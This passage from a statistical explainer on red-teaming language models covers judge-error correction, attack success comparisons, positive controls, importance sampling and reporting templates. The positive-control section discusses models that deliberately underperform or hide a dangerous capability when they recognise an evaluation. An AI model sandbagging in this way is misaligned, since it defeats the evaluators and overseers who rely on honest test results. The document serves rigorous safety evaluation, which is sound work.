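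| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, first judge | Gemma's estimated lead, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting the raw comparison with the same error rates for both models made it worse, and the 95% intervals excluded the true difference. The correction divides by s − f, which for Gemma's answers was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but greatly overestimated its size. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model,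 with an interval, before trusting any correction.

### A judge that flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. When q is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is −f/(s − f), which is never positive for a judge with s > f, so the correction cannot recover any of the defects.

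Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human data, a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. That is correct when the judge's sensitivity is unknown. If the sensitivity were known to be 90%, no flags in 100 outputs would give a 95% upper bound of 3.3% on the true rate. At a sensitivity of 10%, the bound would be about 30%, and it disappears as the sensitivity approaches zero.

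In this case the sensitivity was close to zero because the developers' check ignored the judge's notes. The judge had often detected the defects, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, did not respond, or broke a fixed rule. A red team should therefore calibrate the whole process that produces its count, including any filters and rules applied after the judge.

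Human labels can also be wrong. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the chatbot's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and both found defects in eight of the same conversations. Labeling mistakes can matter a great deal when false alarms are few. In the example with 200 harmless outputs, if one of the two the judge flagged were really harmful, the estimated false-positive rate would fall to 0.5%, and the estimated risk rate would rise from 0.22% to 0.78%.

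### The attack method as a hidden factor

Even a perfect judge can score only the outputs that the team's attack produces. Let u be the rate at which the strongest realistic attack would elicit the behaviour, and let e be the fraction of that rate that the team's method achieves. The team's risk rate is then p = e × u.

Three successes in 100 trials fit a perfect attack on a model with u = 3%, and equally well an attack with e = 3% on a model that a better attacker could exploit every time, so neither factor is structurally identifiable. With an imperfect judge, the flag rate becomes

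q = f + (s − f) × e × u

Labelling outputs helps to determine s and f but not e, because people can label only the outputs that the attack drew out.

Kaur asks how often a procedure would succeed against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one. If the procedure fails, the odds shift towards the acceptable model by the ratio of the two failure probabilities. Kaur's illustrative examples include the following.

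| Success rate against a dangerous model | Success rate against an acceptable model | Result | Shift in the odds towards "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 failed campaign | 9-fold |
| 90% | 85% | 5 failed campaigns | 7.6-fold |
| 90% | 90% | any number of failures | none |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 failed prompts | 1.3-fold |

A single failed campaign in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rates in the last row. The first three attack methods have the same success rate against a dangerous model, but their failures provide very different amounts of evidence. Kaur therefore rejects attack success alone as a measure of an evaluation's worth.

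Similarly, when an attack succeeds, the odds shift towards "dangerous" by the ratio of the success rates, which is nine in the first row and only 1.06 in the second. A method can succeed against acceptable models because its requests are nearly harmless, or because it generates so many outputs that the judge eventually raises a false alarm.

The calculation also depends on counting trials correctly. An expert who adapts each message to the last reply is running one trial. Kaur therefore requires a repetition to start again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If an expert sends 100 such messages without success, counting them as 100 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the success rate, while counting them as one trial gives an upper bound of 95%.

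### Testing the attack on a model known to be dangerous

A *positive control* supplies some of the missing information. The team runs the same attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and the success rate estimates how well the method works. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable, but an upper limit on that rate is enough for a cautious calculation.

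A few control campaigns leave a lot of uncertainty about how much to infer from a failed attack. Suppose the attack succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the reference model, and its success rate against acceptable models is known to be 10%. One failed campaign against a new model would then shift the odds toward the model being acceptable by an estimated factor of nine. But the Clopper-Pearson interval for nine successes in ten runs from 55.5% to 99.7%, so the factor could be anywhere from 2 to about 360.

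The control also depends on the new model responding to the attack as the reference model does. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. In that case the control overstates how well the attack would work on the new model, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The product e × u is again unidentifiable, because the team knows e only for the reference model.

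Repeating the campaign doesn't solve this if the model's behaviour in every campaign depends on whether it has recognised the test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and hiding the capability throughout. Otherwise, each campaign succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. If campaigns were independent, five failures would shift the odds towards the acceptable model by a factor of 59,049. With the chance of hiding, the shift is only about threefold. After 20 failures, the evidence slightly favours the dangerous model, because an acceptable one would probably have produced at least one success by then. The team cannot learn how likely the model is to hide from more trials of the same kind, and the control doesn't help if the reference model does not hide.

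### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to compare models or attacks, hoping that shared errors will cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison sound. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each observed rate must accurately measure its underlying probability (*measurement validity*).

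They show how the first condition can fail with a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. The Generation Exploitation figure came from generating 392 responses to each request under various settings and selecting the one that looked most harmful, while the GCG figure came from a single response per request. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The two figures therefore do not show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would also score GCG on the best of 392 attempts.

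The second condition can fail even if the judge is equally accurate for both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly, but the expected flag rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% for the first model, against 90% and 30% for the second. The flag rates differ only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model.

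Real models can cause such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. Attacks can also cause them, since adding strings of nonsense may produce confused responses that judges wrongly flag.

If two models have the same sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the difference between their flag rates is (s − f) times the difference between their true rates. The ranking is correct on average, but the ratio of the flag rates can be misleading. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, true rates of 0.1% and 0.5% produce flag rates of 1.09% and 1.45%, so a fivefold difference in risk looks like an increase of about a third.

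Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) suggests that separate figures for each attack might be enough, because it finds that uncertainty about the judge depends mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model. However, it calculates its error bars from an accuracy figure for each attack, so the method itself may make them similar across models. In Fiedler's biology results, the model clearly did matter. Following the full recommendation for four attacks on three models would take 12 calibration sets. With 200 harmless outputs in each, people would have to label 2,400 outputs. If the judge raised two false alarms in a set, its false-positive rate for that model and attack could still be anywhere between 0.12% and 3.6%.

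## Ways to pin a rate down

Every way to narrow a wide interval has a drawback. Running more trials takes time and money, and methods that need fewer trials rely on access to the model's weights or on assumptions that can't be fully checked against the data. Planning the trials better requires the least, because the team only changes how it spends its existing budget.

### More prompts or more attempts

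Suppose a team can run 1,000 trials, and the success rates of its prompts follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.09 between attempts on the same prompt. The table shows how dividing the trials among prompts affects the effective sample size and the number of repeated successes, which show how much the prompts differ.

| Prompts × attempts per prompt | Effective sample size for the average rate | Expected prompts with two or more successes |
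|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 500 × 2 | 917 | 0.5 |
| 100 × 10 | 550 | 2.0 |
| 50 × 20 | 367 | 2.3 |
| 10 × 100 | 100 | 1.5 |

With 1,000 trials, trying each prompt once is best for estimating the average success rate, while about 20 attempts per prompt is best for estimating how much the rate varies between prompts. More attempts per prompt would leave too few prompts. Ten is a reasonable compromise. Still, no plan yields more than 2.3 repeat successes on average, so 1,000 trials cannot describe the variation in this pool well.

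The table leaves out the effort of writing new prompts. If writing a prompt takes as much effort as c attempts, the best number of attempts per prompt for estimating the average is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation. With c = 10, that is about nine attempts if ρ is 0.1 and three if ρ is 0.5.

Feng and colleagues measured how the number of queries and the number of attempts per query affect the error of SABER, their beta-binomial forecasting method. Its average error was 2.9 percentage points with 40 queries, 2.1 with 80 and 1.7 with all 159. Going from 50 to 200 attempts per query cut the error in forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 2.3 points to 1.3, so quadrupling either number reduced the error by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. Errors were larger when they gave each query a random number of attempts, between one and twice the average, than when they split the same budget evenly.

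Most red teams should expect larger errors than these, because the attacks here succeeded often and the forecast made with all 159 queries was for the same queries that supplied the data. In a forecast for a wider pool, the choice of 159 queries would add a standard error of up to four percentage points.

### Sampling from an altered model

When a behaviour is very rare, almost no trials produce it, so dividing the budget well is not enough. *Importance sampling* draws outputs from an altered model that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

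For one fixed prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The risk rate is the sum over all possible outputs:

p = Σ P(x) × h(x)

Let Q(x) be the altered model's probability of producing x. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of w(x) × h(x) over outputs from the altered model, where the weight w(x) is P(x)/Q(x). The team therefore samples n outputs from the altered model and calculates

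estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ)

Each term has an expected value of p, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. The only condition is that Q(x) is above zero for every harmful output the original model can produce. The team can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output.

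Suppose the risk rate is one in 10,000, and the altered model makes every harmful output 5,000 times more likely, so it behaves harmfully half the time. Each harmful output then has a weight of 1/5,000. A run of 500 samples contains about 250 harmful outputs, and the estimate has a relative standard error of 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need five million trials for the same precision, and 500 ordinary trials would contain no harmful outputs 95% of the time.

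### How the variance explodes

Few altered models raise all harmful outputs equally. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the variance into two parts. Relative to p², it is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the probability that the altered model produces the behaviour. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the mix of harmful outputs differs between the two models. It is zero if the altered model raises the probability of every harmful output by the same factor, and it can be very large if the altered model rarely produces some of them.

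Suppose instead that the harmful outputs in the example come in two kinds, each with a probability of one in 20,000 under the original model. The altered model produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in a million samples. In 1,999 runs out of 2,000, the 500 samples contain none of the second kind, and the estimate is about one in 20,000, half the true rate. Its 95% interval is roughly 4.6 to 5.4 per 100,000, which excludes the true rate of 10 per 100,000. In the remaining run, a single output of the second kind, with a weight of 50, raises the estimate to 10%, a thousand times too high. The average of the estimates over many runs is the true rate, but almost no team would get an estimate close to it.

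The true relative standard error is about 2,200%, while the estimate from the samples is 4.5%. A common check, the *effective sample size*, measures how unequal the weights of the sampled outputs are. Among the harmful outputs here, it would equal the number sampled, its best possible value, because all those in a typical run have the same weight. *Iterative Unalignment* warns that observed weights cannot guarantee that the sampling covers outputs that never appeared. If the altered model could not produce the second kind at all, even unlimited samples would leave the estimate at half the true rate.

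### Results on harmful queries

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each of 313 queries. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also measured how often two models invented facts or flattered users. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

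The comparison is weak evidence about rates below one in 10,000. One success in 10,000 ordinary samples gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 2.5 to 560 in a million. The comparison also excluded queries with no successes. A query with a true rate of one in 100,000 therefore had only a 10% chance of being included, and if it was, its reference value was at least ten times too high.

Some of the estimates are far too small to check. For one query, the estimated risk was five in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B, yet one of 25 ordinary rewordings of that query had an estimated risk of 14% on Qwen2.5-7B. An estimate of zero from an importance sampler doesn't prove that a model is safe, and neither does a run of ordinary trials without failures.

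Importance sampling is also vulnerable to judge errors. If the original model almost always refuses and the altered model refuses half the time, each refusal has a weight of about two. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 samples, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times a true rate of one in 10,000.

The method also needs the model's weights, so most outside red teams can't use it. Angell and colleagues hope later versions will need less access.

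### Three other rare-event methods

Three other methods published in 2026 estimate different quantities and offer different guarantees.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative unalignment | Probability of a yes-or-no event in the output for one prompt | Weights | Unbiased if the altered model can produce every relevant output |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | Probability that a chosen token is the model's top prediction on a random input | Internal activations | Approximately unbiased if the fitted distribution of activations is correct |
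| Sound probabilistic bounds | Lower bound on the probability of a harmful output for one prompt | Token probabilities and internal activations | Never above the true rate, as the judge defines harm |

*Iterative Unalignment* also uses importance sampling, but it estimates the probabilities of much rarer events. It covers 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models. Most were simple, such as a given word appearing in the output, so that the researchers could calculate accurate reference probabilities from the model's token probabilities. For events rarer than one in ten million in the smaller model, 95% of estimates using 128 samples each were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

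Preparing the altered model takes computing time, so the method saves computing overall only for rare events. For a sequence of three words with a probability of 0.26%, it used 12 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling but about 60 times more computing. For a sequence with a probability of about one in a million, it used 35 times less computing. A red team that expects a rate near 1% should run more ordinary trials instead.

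*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into steps. For example, a chance of one in a billion is the product of nine successive chances of one in ten. At each step, the algorithm keeps the samples closest to the event, copies them and varies the copies, then records what share reach the next step. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability of the event.

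Parulekar and Liu apply this method to activations, the numbers a model computes internally, instead of to text. They draw the starting samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. If the tails of that distribution are wrong, more sampling will not correct the estimate, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to this problem.

Tests of the method used three very small models and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Two older importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. Among the methods that worked, the ranking depended on how the score penalized errors. Multilevel splitting did best or about equal best when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the score penalized underestimates much more, an older method did best because it tends to overestimate.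 A developer deciding about a catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer that bias.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the rate with no random error. They search for harmful outputs, calculate the exact probability of each, and add these up. Because they find only some of the harmful outputs, the sum can never exceed the true rate, although a poor search makes the sum smaller.

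The search can give a lower limit above zero, which a clean run cannot. In the experiments, ordinary sampling with the same budget of about 1,000 tokens found no harmful outputs, so its lower limit was zero. The search gave lower limits between zero and about 1.3 in a million. The upper limits still came from Clopper-Pearson intervals, because no search can rule out harmful outputs it has not found. In the best case, the upper limit was 10%, about 75,000 times the lower limit. That interval is finite even on a logarithmic scale, but far too wide for most decisions.

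The certainty also depends on the judge. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words, which can flag a harmless answer that mentions one.

### Time to the first unsafe output

Instead of asking how often a prompt produces unsafe outputs, a team can ask how many attempts pass before the first one. If attempts are independent and each has probability p, the time T to the first unsafe output satisfies

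P(T > t) = (1 − p)^t

For a rate p, the average wait is 1/p attempts, or 1,000 if the rate is one in 1,000. There is a 90% chance that the wait is longer than about 0.105/p attempts, or 105 at the same rate.

If a prompt has produced nothing unsafe after ten attempts, the team knows only that T is more than ten. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*, and medical researchers face it whenever a patient is still alive at the end of a study. Leaving out censored prompts can badly distort the result. If every prompt has a rate of 1% and the team stops after ten attempts, about 90% of prompts will be censored. The others will have failed after 5.4 attempts on average, so an estimate based on them alone would be 18%.

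The likelihood correctly accounts for prompts that had not failed when testing stopped. If p is the failure rate per attempt, a prompt that first fails on attempt T contributes (1 − p)^(T − 1) × p, and a prompt censored after C attempts contributes (1 − p)^C. If all prompts share one rate, the product is the ordinary binomial likelihood, so recording waiting times adds no information about that rate. Recording them helps when rates differ and the team wants a bound for each prompt.

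Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, calculate such bounds in three steps.

1. Train a program to predict, from a prompt's text, how many attempts will probably pass before an unsafe output.
2. Choose how many attempts to make on each prompt in a separate calibration set, and run them. The choice may depend on the prompt but not on the outputs.
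3. Use the calibration prompts to estimate how often the predicted bounds are too high. Choose the least cautious setting at which the estimated share of errors stays at or below 10%.

The third step can use only prompts that received enough attempts to check the prediction. To compensate for the rest, it weights each checked prompt by 1 divided by that prompt's chance of receiving enough attempts. Large weights make the estimate erratic, so Davidov and colleagues set these chances to keep the average weight low. Each prompt gets either no attempts or exactly as many as the check requires, and a prompt that requires four times as many attempts is about half as likely to get any.

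With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n)

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. This holds even if the predictions are poor. It also holds if the attempts on a prompt depend on one another, as when an attacker adapts to each reply. The prompts themselves must be independent and come from the same source as those in later use.

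The guarantee is weak for a small red team. With 200 calibration prompts, δ = 5% and every prompt fully checked (γ = 1), the formula subtracts 32 percentage points, so the team can guarantee only 58% coverage. With 20,000 prompts, it subtracts 3 points. Davidov and colleagues had far more data, about 30 million responses from a small Llama model to nearly 100,000 prompts, judged by an automatic classifier. Their bounds had close to 90% coverage at every budget they tried.

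The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts, so the bound could be wrong for every one of the most dangerous 10% of prompts and still meet it. Davidov and colleagues caution that 90% coverage may not hold among prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds.

Feng and colleagues used SABER to predict how many attempts per query an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of a set of queries. Using 200 attempts per query, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three set-ups, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, though they required little extrapolation.

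### Simpler models and borrowed data

A team that cannot collect more data can still narrow its interval by estimating fewer quantities. This is harmless for a developer who needs only the average rate. But if the decision depends on the variation between prompts, assuming there is none gives a falsely narrow interval, as it did for the test of 20 prompts.

*Pooling* estimates a separate rate for each prompt but also uses the results from the other prompts. In the beta-binomial model, the pool's Beta distribution is the prior for each prompt's rate, so a prompt with k successes in m attempts has an estimated rate of (α + k)/(α + β + m). This is a weighted average of the prompt's own success rate and the pool's average, with a weight of m/(m + α + β) on the prompt's own rate. With Beta(0.1, 9.9) and ten attempts, that weight is one half. A prompt with no successes then gets an estimate of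 0.5% instead of zero, and a prompt with one success gets 5.5% instead of 10%.

The case for pooling is strong if the team cares about average accuracy. Pooling halves the mean squared error of the estimates for this pool of prompts, as doubling the number of attempts would. The prompts also come from one pool by design, so it makes sense to use the results for each prompt to help estimate the rates for the others.

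However, pooling is least accurate for the prompts that matter most. A prompt that works half the time and succeeds in five of its ten attempts gets a pooled estimate of only 25.5%. A team looking for its most dangerous prompts should therefore run more trials on any prompt with several successes rather than rely on the pooled estimate.

Pooling across AI models requires a stronger assumption, because a new model is not a random draw from a pool of old ones. In the earlier example, adding 900 clean trials of an older model to 100 clean trials of a new one lowered the upper bound from 2.9% to 0.3%. A compromise is to count each old trial as a tenth of a trial, which gives a bound of 1.6%, but the data cannot determine the right fraction. A new model with a rate of 2% would still produce 100 clean trials 13% of the time, so clean results from both models are weak evidence that the models are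 alike.

The team could use a larger statistical model to estimate how much rates vary between AI models, and choose the fraction based on that estimate. This works if the team has tested many models and seen plenty of successes. With three models and no successes, the likelihood hardly limits the variation between models, so the variation is itself practically unidentifiable.

### When a prior hides the lack of data

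An informative prior is another way to use earlier knowledge, and ignoring sound knowledge wastes evidence. But readers can't tell from the final interval whether the data or the prior made it narrow. As an earlier comparison showed, different priors can change the estimated rate a hundredfold after 100 clean trials.

Data can sometimes reveal a bad prior. Suppose a developer uses a Beta(1, 999) prior because its earlier models had rates of about one in 1,000. The new model then produces three successes in 100 trials. The 95% posterior interval is about 0.1% to 0.8%, almost entirely below the likelihood-ratio interval of 0.75% to 7.6%. The prior outweighs the data because it counts as 1,000 earlier trials. But if the prior were right, only about one in 1,400 such 100-trial tests would produce three or more successes, so the developer has good reason to doubt it.

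A run with no successful attacks never contradicts an optimistic prior, whether or not the model is safe, because the prior predicts that result. Priors therefore need the most scrutiny when a test finds nothing. The team should say where the prior came from and how many trials it is equivalent to, and repeat the calculation with a prior that a sceptical reader would accept.

### What to report

Other people can use a red team's results only if they know what the team counted. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier AI models, Kaur found only one endpoint with an exact numerator and denominator for a binary harm rate. None of the nine described how the trials depended on one another. The missing information is easy to supply, since a developer has the counts as soon as the test ends.

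Kaur also proposes a reporting template in which researchers state the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses. They must also report a Clopper-Pearson bound calculated from the counts, a second bound that allows for the correlation, and the attack's success rate on a positive control. They must decide in advance the smallest difference that the test should detect, so that they cannot choose it to suit the results.

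The template has no entry for a profile likelihood, which belongs in a report when the statistical model has more than one unknown, or for sensitivity to the prior, which belongs there when the analysis is Bayesian. The earlier test of 20 prompts, three of which succeeded once each, would need only a short entry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One response to one prompt, in a new conversation |
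| Prompts and attempts | 20 random prompts, five attempts each |
| Successes | 3 in 100 trials |
| Successes by prompt | 17 prompts with none, three with one |
| 95% interval for the average rate | 0.62% to 8.5% (Clopper-Pearson, assuming independent trials) |
| 95% profile interval for ASR@1,000 | 33% to 100%, or 16% to 100% with the more cautious threshold |
| Sensitivity to the prior | ASR@1,000 is 38% if α + β is 1, and over 99% if α + β is 100 |

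Outsiders can use the fourth row to refit the beta-binomial model and compute every interval in the table. The first three rows would be the same if one prompt had produced all three successes, but the forecast would be very different.

A team that uses importance sampling should also report how many of its samples were harmful and how much of the estimate came from the largest weight. If one output accounts for most of the estimate, the interval is unreliable. Evenly spread weights don't prove that the interval is reliable, so the team should also run some ordinary trials and check that the number of successes is consistent with the estimate. In the example with two kinds of harmful output, 100,000 ordinary trials would produce about ten successes, while the typical importance-sampling estimate predicts five.
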